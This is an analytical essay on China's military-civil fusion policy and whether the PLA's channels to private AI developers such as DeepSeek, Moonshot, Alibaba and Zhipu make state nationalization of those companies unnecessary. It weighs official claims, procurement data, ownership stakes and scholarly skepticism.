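# Military-civil fusion and the Chinese military's access to private frontier AI

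## Military-civil fusion and the companies it concerns

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is China's policy of integrating its civilian and defense economies so that each strengthens the other. The government wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, to draw on civilian companies, laboratories and universities as well as its traditional suppliers, the state arms makers. AI is one of the fields where officials hope to gain most. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, listed AI and robotics among the strategic technologies in which fusion might make the largest difference. Many of China's most capable AI models come from private companies, so the policy is relevant to who controls those companies.

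### From Deng to Xi

The idea of military-civil fusion is older than the term. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合), under which the defense sector mostly helped the civilian economy rather than the reverse. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) recounts that Deng encouraged military-linked state enterprises to make civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. He wanted to boost the civilian economy and make the defense sector more efficient. The civilian economy came first because Mao's policies had devastated it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

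Hu Jintao introduced the term "fusion" in 2007, when he urged the Party Congress to "take a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes fusion from Deng's policy by its closer coordination, its more even balance between military and civilian development, and its shift from combining the two sectors to integrating them.

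According to Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, when he called on the country to "deeply implement" it. In 2017 the Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as its first director. Every province then created its own commission, with an office to carry out its directives. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, describes the central commission as a group of high-level leaders who run the most powerful party, state and military bodies. He expects it to share the lead with the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party established in March 2023.

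McFaul and colleagues write that Beijing has two aims for military-civil fusion. It wants closer ties between the military and civilian sectors so that the PLA can draw on technology from the wider economy. It also wants more competition for military contracts, which officials try to create by lowering the barriers that keep civilian firms from bidding. McFaul and colleagues judge that a decade of these reforms has had mixed success. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defense-policy magazine, procurement reform and fusion are major priorities of the five-year plan that begins in 2026, but entrenched problems in the party-state, where officials advance more by patronage than by competence, still limit reform.

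### Why officials stopped using the term

The phrase "military-civil fusion" rarely appears in recent Chinese policy documents. Martinson reports that Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019. The five-year plan outlines that the government issued in March 2021 and March 2026 do not include it. Companies have also become reluctant to use the phrase. The Wire China's *China’s Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies had begun obscuring the name of a state-run investment fund that backs dual-use firms.

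Cheung attributes the decline to foreign criticism. The Chinese government promoted fusion loudly in the mid-2010s, with trade fairs and open research, then censored the term in 2019 as objections mounted abroad. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes how fusion went from a subject for a few specialists to a topic in speeches by the US vice president and secretary of state. Both men said that Chinese companies must by law share their technology with the military, a claim that a later section on Chinese law examines. In May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of Chinese students and experts with ties to organizations that took part in fusion, and that November he restricted American investment in companies that support the PLA. After that, the label could cost a company or a university money. McFaul and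 colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear, but Cheung's account fits the dates well.

The goals of military-civil fusion seem to have stayed the same. McFaul and colleagues say this directly, and Martinson has gathered the evidence. The Party kept the fusion strategy in its Charter when it revised the Charter in 2022, and Shandong's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan barely mentions fusion, yet its appendix lists a forthcoming provincial plan for the "deep development" of fusion, from which Martinson infers an unpublished national plan. A Qingdao laboratory that a civilian institute runs with the PLA Navy Submarine Academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its work on undersea warfare. This is good evidence that the policy survived, but it comes from provincial offices and marine research, and none of it concerns an AI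 company.

Officials now prefer the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力), which Xi first used in 2017 at a meeting of the fusion commission. An essay in War on the Rocks on that year's Party Congress describes it as a system that mobilizes all the resources of state and society to raise China's overall power. Cheung adds that the phrase refers more to a process than to a structure, despite the word "system", and that in this process civilian, security and military bodies pool their resources across central and provincial government and across state and private firms. In the major Chinese media and defense outlets that Cheung searched, the phrase averaged fewer than 20 mentions a year from 2017 to 2021, then reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi spoke about it to military delegates.

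Scholars differ on how the two terms relate. Cheung treats the integrated system as fusion's successor, "bigger, bolder, and broader", while McFaul and colleagues treat it as what fusion is meant to create. The difference matters little for AI developers, since the fusion commission oversees both. The newer phrase is still in use. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* reports that Party documents in late 2025 tied it to "new quality combat forces", a term for joining emerging technologies to military capabilities.

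### What the PLA wants from AI

PLA writers expect AI and related technologies to shape future wars, which they call "intelligentized warfare." Xi has pressed the PLA to move quickly toward it.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and found that the PLA was buying mainly for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail), information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. It was putting particular effort into undersea vehicles and surveillance, where the United States has long been ahead, and into adaptive radar and other means of jamming and blinding American sensors and networks. Some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, but laboratories with PLA ties were working on target recognition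 and fire control that such weapons could use.

Those contracts predate ChatGPT, and most of the work in them requires specialized systems that process sonar, radar or images. A general-purpose language model would help with some of it, especially intelligence analysis. By 2023 and 2024, the years that McFaul and colleagues studied, the purchases included language models as well as vision models, autonomous vehicles and logistics systems. How much the PLA could gain from the companies in the next part therefore depends on how much of intelligentized warfare uses models like theirs.

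### The suppliers and the developers

The PLA's traditional suppliers are state-owned enterprises, including the conglomerates China Electronics Technology Group and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, and the arms maker NORINCO. Research institutions also supply the PLA, including the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Seven Sons of National Defense, a group of universities with close ties to the defense industry. Civilian universities without well-documented defense links also win some military AI contracts.

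CSET's researchers classify every other company as a "nontraditional vendor", meaning a supplier that does not report state ownership. The classification relies on what companies disclose about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues say that many such vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. In the procurement figures in later sections, "private" therefore means that a company reports no state owner.

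Most of these vendors are *integrators*, which build products around models that other companies trained, such as a program that searches and summarizes a headquarters' documents. The companies that make headlines are mostly *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The main Chinese examples here are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

Integrators can work this way because Chinese developers publish many of their best models. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers set during training, and run or modify the model without the developer's involvement. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

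The same headline about a Chinese AI company and the military can therefore result from three different events. A private vendor may sell something to the PLA. The PLA, or an integrator working for it, may use a developer's published model, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Or the developer may help the PLA directly, with engineers, custom training or unreleased models. Only in the third case has the frontier developer done anything for the military beyond publishing its work.

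### Who owns the frontier developers

DeepSeek took outside investors for the first time in June 2026. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). Liang was still the largest backer in the 2026 round, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

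A second round in the autumn raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the largest contributors. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom also invested. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information, reports that state investors supplied 27% of this round, compared with 2% of the first and about 19% of the two combined.

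These percentages are shares of the money raised, not of DeepSeek itself. The partnership that holds the second-round investors owns only 17.3% of the company, so the state's 27% of that round comes to a little under 5% of DeepSeek. The investors in the partnership also have no votes, as 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, on Hangzhou's city news site. Liang keeps control because he owns 99% of the business that manages the partnership, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The exception is the national AI fund, which invested outside the non-voting arrangement in the first round but put in only about 980 million yuan.

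Moonshot's backers are mostly private as well. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG, the delivery company Meituan and, since May 2026, China Mobile. Chinese regulators have also changed Moonshot's legal structure without buying a share in it. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that, as the company prepared for a stock listing, it had to unwind the overseas holding company at the top of its structure after regulators intervened.

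Alibaba and Zhipu are listed companies. Alibaba is also, through its stake in Moonshot, part-owner of a rival.

### From customer to owner

Formal nationalization means transferring ownership of a company, or full legal control over it, to the state. The definition includes control because a government that made every important decision would in effect have nationalized the company, even if the shares had not changed hands. Several relationships that fall short of nationalization follow, in order of how much control the state has.

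| The state as | What it holds | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | A contract on market terms | The freedom to turn down the sale |
| Patron of a favored supplier | A contract, plus benefits it can withdraw | The freedom to refuse, at a price |
| Minority shareholder | Some shares, with or without votes | Control of what it builds and for whom |
| Director of a contractor | The power to order particular work | Its owners and the rest of its business |
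| Owner | Ownership or full legal control | Whatever the state chooses to leave it |

Favored suppliers benefit from subsidies, reputation, and access to contracts that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition, often at better margins than civilian sales, according to McFaul and colleagues. DeepSeek and Moonshot each have a minority state shareholder, though DeepSeek's has almost no say in the company. A company need not move from supplying the military to state ownership to state direction in that order. The state could direct a developer in which it owns no shares, if the law allows it, and it could also hold shares in a developer for years and collect only dividends.

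The table does not cover the PLA's use of open-weight models. The PLA can download these without a contract, shares or an order, and the developer has no opportunity to refuse. Access to a company's technology therefore does not always require control over the company, and the argument over nationalization is largely about how closely the two are linked.

The fusion channels between the PLA and China's private AI developers are purchase, download, hiring, joint research and legal demand. Views differ on whether these give the PLA enough to make formal nationalization unnecessary. Some hold that they do, because the state can already get what it wants while private owners bear the costs and risks. Skeptics of fusion respond that the military gets little from the frontier developers themselves, whatever it downloads or buys from smaller vendors. Others argue that once AI is powerful enough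 to decide the balance of power between states, no government will leave it in private hands, however well the present channels work.

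## The view that existing channels make nationalization unnecessary

US officials, congressional committees and scholars of China have each argued part of the case that fusion makes nationalization unnecessary. None of those discussed here argues all of it. Put together, their claims give an argument in four steps:

1. The PLA can buy, download, hire or demand what private AI companies make.
2. Private companies in a competitive market produce better AI than a state owner would.
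3. State ownership would bring sanctions, drive away researchers and lose foreign customers.
4. Beijing therefore gains by leaving the companies private.

This argument is a reconstruction, and it assumes both that the PLA can get what it needs from private companies and that a takeover would harm them. If the PLA could not get what it needs, the government would have a reason to take a company over despite the harm. If a state owner could run the companies just as well and keep their customers, a takeover would be unnecessary but would do little harm, and Beijing might want one anyway for the extra control.

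### What American officials say about access

US officials have made the strongest claims about access. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, told the US Chamber of Commerce in *Preventing U.S. Industry’s Exploitation by China’s “Military-Civil Fusion” Strategy* that any technology held by someone under China's jurisdiction "can and will be diverted" whenever the military or the security services ask for it. He added that the American government cannot force citizens to give technology to the Pentagon, while in China doing so is "both easy and routine". The State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, a web page from the same period, calls "the elimination of barriers" between the civilian and military sectors a key part of fusion. It lists methods including investment in private companies, recruitment of talent, direction of academic research, forced technology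 transfer and theft.

Ford was asking American companies to vet their Chinese partners because he worried that Western technology would leak through them to the PLA. The possibility of diversion is enough to justify that vetting. But the argument that nationalization is unnecessary holds only if the PLA's access is dependable and covers what Chinese companies invent themselves.

Members of Congress and their advisers have since applied the claim to AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2023), which advises Congress, found that fusion had made "rapid progress" in military AI by drawing on commercial advances. In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China wrote that Chinese law compels companies to share data with the authorities and that compliance with state ideology is "a prerequisite for survival". Those passages, which are about users' data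 and a chatbot's censorship, describe an obedient company but don't show what the military gets from it.

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was more direct in January 2026. In a notice about a letter to the commerce secretary, he described DeepSeek as "now integrated" into PLA systems (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). That could be true even if DeepSeek never dealt with the PLA, because anyone can download its models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote in a joint report that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

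All of these officials assert only the first step. They recommend export controls, checks on business partners, or limits on Chinese models in the United States, and do not discuss whether Beijing would gain by owning the companies. The researchers Cheung and Lau (2025) go slightly further in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, though they do not discuss nationalization either. They write that, given fusion, the PLA's use of DeepSeek was "only ever a matter of time", and that private companies have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools, perhaps because they respond faster than state-owned enterprises.

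The main reason to doubt the first step is that fusion may work much less well than its critics in Washington assume. Kania called the agenda "incomplete and aspirational" and expected it to fall short of true fusion. Downloading is also a limited route, since it gives the PLA whatever a developer has published but not its unreleased models or its engineers' time. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If developers stopped publishing weights for that reason, the PLA would also lose the free downloads and would have to deal with the companies directly.

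It would be much clearer whether existing channels make nationalization unnecessary if the PLA asked a frontier developer for something unpublished that the developer didn't want to provide, and the outcome became known.

### The economic case for private developers

DeepSeek is the best example for those who think private ownership produces better AI. According to Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025), the Chinese authorities did not notice the company until its launch. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) recounts that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent 1.2 billion yuan in 2019 and 2021 to stockpile roughly 10,000 advanced chips before American export controls began. The money came from the fund's own trading. If the state had owned the whole industry, officials would have had to choose a national AI champion, and in 2021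 they probably would not have picked a hedge fund.

Private owners also pay for the attempts that fail. Alibaba alone committed 380 billion yuan to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, money the state would have to provide if it owned the company. The PLA can already download Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for free.

Beijing's own behavior suggests that officials see the benefit of a freer market, though their tolerance for one comes and goes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, then a "Catch-Up Era" in which the government loosened restrictions to boost growth. According to War on the Rocks, Beijing cancelled the $37 billion stock listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, after its founder Jack Ma criticized regulators, but gave founders more room once competition began to yield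 models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi. It also softened its proposed 2023 rules on generative AI under pressure from industry. War on the Rocks adds that this latitude did not last.

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the Select Committee, says that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Many competing companies with commercial customers suit the goal of widespread use better than a single state laboratory would.

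The same testimony also contains the best evidence against this view. Chinese developers, especially startups, are short of advanced chips and capital. Chan puts Alibaba's planned spending at more than $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Rival companies waste scarce chips by training similar models separately, and a state owner could pool those chips for one large effort.

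*China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025) describes an earlier state-led effort, in which Mao's government concentrated its few resources on nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. Most Chinese science at the time copied foreign designs, but the strategic programs did original research because they had no foreign technology to copy. Cheung calls the system Xi is building a "techno-security state" and reports that Beijing has set up about two dozen innovation consortia for strategic industries, led by central state-owned enterprises with private companies as members. This arrangement suggests that the government does not simply trust the market.

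The bomb program is a weaker precedent for nationalization than it looks. Its builders knew what they were trying to make because other countries had already made it, and Cheung notes that the output of strategic weapons stayed low. AI developers work on a product that changes every few months, and they have to keep users. The state can also pool chips without buying companies, for example by building computing centers and renting out time on them.

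The private sector's advantage in finding good companies shrinks once everyone knows which ones they are. Beijing could take over DeepSeek today without guessing. The remaining harm would be to later companies, whose founders would have seen Liang Wenfeng lose control of DeepSeek. A fair test of the economic case would be to give a state-owned laboratory as many chips as DeepSeek and the same freedom to hire. If it kept pace for a few years, the claim that private ownership makes better AI would have little support.

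### What a takeover might cost

Sanctions are the most familiar of the possible drawbacks. Defense One cites CSET's finding that the United States has not sanctioned the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions that win the PLA's AI contracts. According to CSET, Cole McFaul, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that the range of technologies involved shows Washington's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain" China's military modernization. The finding does not establish Defense One's further inference that China is tricking foreign customers into supporting its military. Many of these vendors are small, and American officials may not have noticed them.

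American agencies have listed large Chinese companies despite their private ownership. In June 2026 Asia Times reported that the Pentagon had named Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, none of them state-owned, on its Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". Zhipu has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so exports to it need a license. The premise holds only if American agencies treat a state-owned company more harshly than a private one that does the same work for the PLA.

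Losing researchers might do more harm. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) warns that a nationalized lab could lose its best people, work more slowly and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. Official plans to raise pay and make it easier to move between companies and research institutes suggest that Beijing worries about this too. How many people left would depend on what else the state took over. Researchers could move across town to Alibaba if only DeepSeek were nationalized, but if the state took over every frontier developer, they would have to go abroad or change fields, and fewer probably would. Nobody has tried either approach, so this part of the premise rests on judgment.

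Formal state ownership would give foreign governments an easy reason to ban Chinese AI models, and China has much to gain from foreign customers. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen. According to the House committees, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

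Washington may not need nationalization as a reason to restrict Chinese AI companies. ByteDance is private, and it still had to give up majority ownership of TikTok's American business. Companies that use Chinese models also seem to care less about who owns the developer than about cost, customization and performance, which the House committees found drive adoption. Since many users download the weights for free, Beijing would lose more influence than revenue if they left. The main unknown is whether a company like Airbnb would drop Qwen if the Chinese state bought Alibaba, or only if Washington ordered it to.

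### Those who draw the conclusion

The Cairo Review states most clearly that Beijing has little reason to nationalize. It argues that because Beijing already has party channels, security reviews, model registration, procurement and control over computing, "it has less need to jump directly to formal seizure". The magazine calls the result "state steering". It also sums up the economic case against nationalization, warning that "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance".

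Nye and Sun reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that technology companies practice "proactive alignment", adjusting their plans to state goals before anyone orders them to. Companies remember the crackdown, including the 8 billion yuan fine that regulators imposed on the ride-hailing company Didi after it listed in New York against their wishes. They also depend on the state for computing power. Shanghai, for example, offered 6 billion yuan in vouchers that could cover a qualifying company's entire bill for renting it. Nye and Sun write that open punishment has therefore become "less necessary".

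Some of the examples that proponents of this view cite have simpler explanations. They present Zhipu's move to Huawei chips as alignment with state priorities, but the United States had just added Zhipu to its Entity List, and the company needed a supplier that Washington could not cut off. Their examples also concern industrial policy, such as using Chinese chips and building data centers. A company that readily does those things might still hesitate over a weapons contract because it could lose customers and staff.

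Zhang (2026), a law professor, compares the government in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* to the operator of a large digital platform that attracts companies with subsidies and then sets the rules. The national AI fund was reportedly still negotiating its investment in DeepSeek when Zhang wrote, and Zhang saw the plan as a way to coordinate DeepSeek's models with Chinese chips and the rest of the domestic industry. If Zhang is right, Beijing can achieve a good deal of coordination through investment without acquiring a company.

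State money makes it harder to say what leaving the companies private means. Fortune (2026) reports that state-backed capital anchors some of the largest Chinese AI funding rounds. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese operating company to government bodies in August 2026, while DeepSeek's founder held 81.6% of its Chinese company. The view has to allow for minority state stakes like Moonshot's, but it rules out the state taking control from the founders.

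None of these authors bases their case on the PLA's access to private AI. The Cairo Review even states that there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. That judgment dates from mid-2026 and may already need revision, because the House committees' November report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force. Still, the reconstructed argument combines claims from people who disagree about the facts. American officials insist that the military can get whatever it wants, while the writers who think nationalization unnecessary are mostly discussing the civilian economy.

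The conclusion is also conditional. The Cairo Review lists five developments that could push Beijing toward harder measures:

- A developer becomes indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
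- Leading developers come to rely on offshore computing or foreign capital in ways Beijing will not accept.

Even then, the magazine expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions. Such measures could turn a private lab into a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". Taken far enough, they would give the state full legal control, which is itself formal nationalization. If the state could order a developer to do anything, nationalization would be unnecessary only in the sense that the state would not need to own the company's shares. The claim therefore has substance only if companies keep some real freedom, including some freedom to turn the military down.

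## The view that fusion gives the military little from frontier developers

Skeptics of fusion think Chinese companies do keep much of that freedom. They argue that the PLA has struggled for decades to bring private technology companies into defense work, and that the leading ones have strong reasons to stay away. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai make this case most fully in their 2021 CNAS brief on the myths of fusion. They do not discuss nationalization, but their case weakens the claim that existing channels give the PLA enough.

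### A goal described as an achievement

Kania and Laskai argue that Beijing wants to eliminate the barriers between China's defense industry and its civilian economy because those barriers are still there. They are replying to American officials, who have often described fusion as though China had already completed it. A US briefing text on the website of the USC US-China Institute, for example, calls it a strategy that "eliminates the barriers". Kania and Laskai think Xi made fusion a national strategy because earlier efforts had stalled, so they see the attention it gets from China's leaders as a sign of weakness. Official Chinese commentary at the time described the country as only just moving from "initial fusion to deep fusion".

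The investment funds set up for fusion illustrate the gap between plans and results. More than 35 appeared after 2015, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion. Kania and Laskai found some evidence that funds did not spend all the money they raised, or overstated how much they had raised. They also suspected that some of the money went straight back to the state-owned defense companies that fusion was supposed to expose to competition.

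Misreading the policy affected American decisions. The May 2020 order restricting visas for Chinese students defined fusion as actions to acquire and divert foreign technology. That describes technology transfer in general and leaves out the main purpose of the policy. Kania and Laskai add in Defense One (2021) that the Trump administration called TikTok an "active" participant in fusion but had little evidence that the app harmed national security. They still take the threat seriously, and write that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

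### Why private companies stayed out

Kania and Laskai put most of the blame on the state-owned enterprises that dominate the defense sector. Xi attacked corruption in the military but largely gave up on reforming these companies, which protect their monopolies. Senior officers had long preferred to buy from them, partly out of familiarity and partly because of graft, even when a private company may have offered something better. Private companies that wanted defense work also had to meet demanding licensing and secrecy rules, and most could earn more from civilian customers.

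As of 2021, companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licenses, and investors from Hong Kong and Macau counted as foreign. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the Nasdaq and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. Such a rule matters a great deal for Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but would probably matter less for DeepSeek, which is mostly owned by its founder.

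Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defense work, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. This is the skeptics' best-known figure, but it is a poor measure of the military's access to frontier AI, because China has only a handful of frontier developers and the PLA could work closely with all of them without changing the percentage.

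Kania and Laskai's own examples show that large AI companies had some involvement with the military. Baidu reportedly had a joint laboratory with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group that worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek also helped organize a machine-reading contest on military intelligence for a department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. In both cases the companies offered more than a published product, though neither case shows how much the PLA gained.

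### Obstacles inside the PLA

CSET researcher Sam Bresnick read 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Many of the writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States but worried that the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it. They doubted that the PLA could build trustworthy systems, secure its networks or keep communications working in an intense war. They also complained about the PLA's data collection and management, its high-end sensors, and its weak standards and testing. The US military has some of these problems too.

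Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that China depends on foreign chips, that the PLA may lack skilled staff, and that its centralized decision-making could limit the use of AI to advise commanders. Bresnick concludes that Washington should "right-size the threat", not that Chinese military AI is harmless.

The articles are several years old, and all but the latest predate ChatGPT. Officers may also exaggerate shortcomings when they want money to fix them. Open-weight models have since made part of the problem easier, because the PLA no longer needs to train a capable language model itself. But downloading a model does not give the PLA sonar recordings, better sensors or a way to test whether a system will work in combat.

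### What later evidence changes

Yang, a researcher in Singapore, warned in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that it might be too soon to judge fusion, because it would take many years and its results might not be visible in the short run. Some results may now be appearing. Lee, a US officer, claims in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (2025) that fusion has sped up the PLA's modernization.

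Contract data from 2023 and 2024 offer mixed evidence for this view. State-owned enterprises and defense-linked research institutions made up eleven of the PLA's top fifteen AI suppliers, and McFaul and colleagues found only one private vendor, iFlytek Digital, with 20 or more contracts. But among suppliers that won at least two contracts, private vendors won more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. They also succeeded in 61% of their recorded bids, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises, although the records omit many losing bids. These results are evidence against the claim that incumbents shut private companies out. McFaul and colleagues do not know whether fusion policy explains the private vendors' success.

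Bresnick, who worked on that study, seems to have shifted emphasis as a result. At the end of 2024, Bresnick published an essay on the obstacles to China's AI power. Less than a year later, Bresnick and McFaul published the essay *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), which CSET summarizes as an account of how rapidly China is bringing civilian innovation into its forces. The two essays are compatible, since a military can buy a lot of civilian technology and still use it badly. And most of the private vendors in the data are not frontier developers.

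Secrecy is another difficulty for the skeptics. Kania and Laskai wrote in 2021 that many institutions working with the military were easy to identify because they advertised it. Since then, the fusion label has become a liability. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* invokes the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and mentions a deep-sea research institute in Hainan that still employs someone to handle fusion work and protect classified information. A frontier developer's lack of visible military ties is therefore weaker evidence of independence in 2026 than it would have been in 2018. The policy that succeeded fusion is also hard to study, and Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, calls it "opaque and still in its infancy".

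The strongest challenge to this view came in November 2026 from the two House committees' report on Chinese models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, recounts that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. They could have been negotiating for custom training of a model or just sitting through a sales presentation. The repeated visits at least suggest that someone in the PLA wanted more from Zhipu than the models it offers for download.

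The same report describes the PLA's interest in running DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models, including for cyber training, which it can do without the developers' involvement. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Few people would conclude from this that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the PLA, and the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models should be interpreted with the same caution.

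The skeptical claim therefore needs to be narrower than it was in 2021. It is no longer plausible that the PLA has little use for what frontier developers publish. The public evidence is still consistent with the PLA getting little direct help from those developers, though the visits to Zhipu make this less certain.

### Beijing's account and the American comparison

The Chinese government says fusion is ordinary. In December 2020, foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying called the integrated development of military and civilian sectors "a common international practice" (Xinhua, *China slams US remarks against military-civilian integration policy*, 2020). Hua said the United States had pursued its own fusion since before the First World War and named Lockheed Martin as a product of it. On this account, Washington applies a double standard to justify a blockade on high technology.

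Beijing has kept to this position in new disputes. After the Pentagon added more technology companies to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, a spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop groundless suppression of Chinese firms* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) also retaliated by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, citing national security and the Pentagon's list.

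Much of the comparison is fair. Kania and Laskai report that Chinese experts regard the United States as the most "fused" country, and that Chinese officials have copied its institutions. The PLA runs competitions in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and it set up a group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology, much like the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. American technology companies have also sought military work more openly than Chinese ones. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, competed for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

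If reports about the Pentagon are right, American frontier developers have faced more direct military requests, at least in public, than anyone has documented for DeepSeek or Moonshot. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about reports that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. Later that month China's defense ministry was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and its spokesperson called for humans to keep control of all weapons that use AI (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026).

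Lockheed Martin is a poor example, however, because it is a traditional arms maker whose closest Chinese counterparts are state-owned conglomerates such as NORINCO. Washington's complaint is mostly about companies that look civilian. Hua's reply also does not address the charge of technology theft, which Kania and Laskai treat as a separate problem from fusion.

The larger difference is that American companies are freer to refuse the military. Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and went on to pursue other defense work. An American company can also take the government to court or complain to the press much more easily than a Chinese one can. Kania and Laskai think these protections help the Pentagon, because companies can work with it without fearing that the state will interfere or that a state-owned rival will steal their technology. The American example thus shows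 that a military can get a great deal from private companies without owning them, but not that the PLA can do so without the legal protections that make companies willing.

### Two opposite conclusions about nationalization

If the skeptics are right that the PLA gets little direct help from frontier developers, Beijing might leave the companies alone because the military does not need their help yet, or take them over because the military needs their help and cannot get it. Whether a takeover makes sense depends on how much help the PLA wants and what is stopping it from getting more.

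Bresnick's work mostly supports leaving the companies alone. If the PLA's main problems are poor data, sensors and testing, then owning DeepSeek would not solve them, and published models may cover most of what the PLA can currently use. But if the PLA fixed its data and networks, it would have more use for unreleased models and for engineers to adapt them, which would make a takeover more attractive.

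Kania and Laskai describe barriers that keep willing suppliers from reaching a military that wants their products. The state created most of these barriers and could remove them without buying any company, so they are a weaker reason for a takeover than they seem. It could loosen the licensing rules or make an exception for a valuable company, which Kania and Laskai think possible. A takeover would be the natural remedy only if the obstacle were an owner who refused to cooperate.

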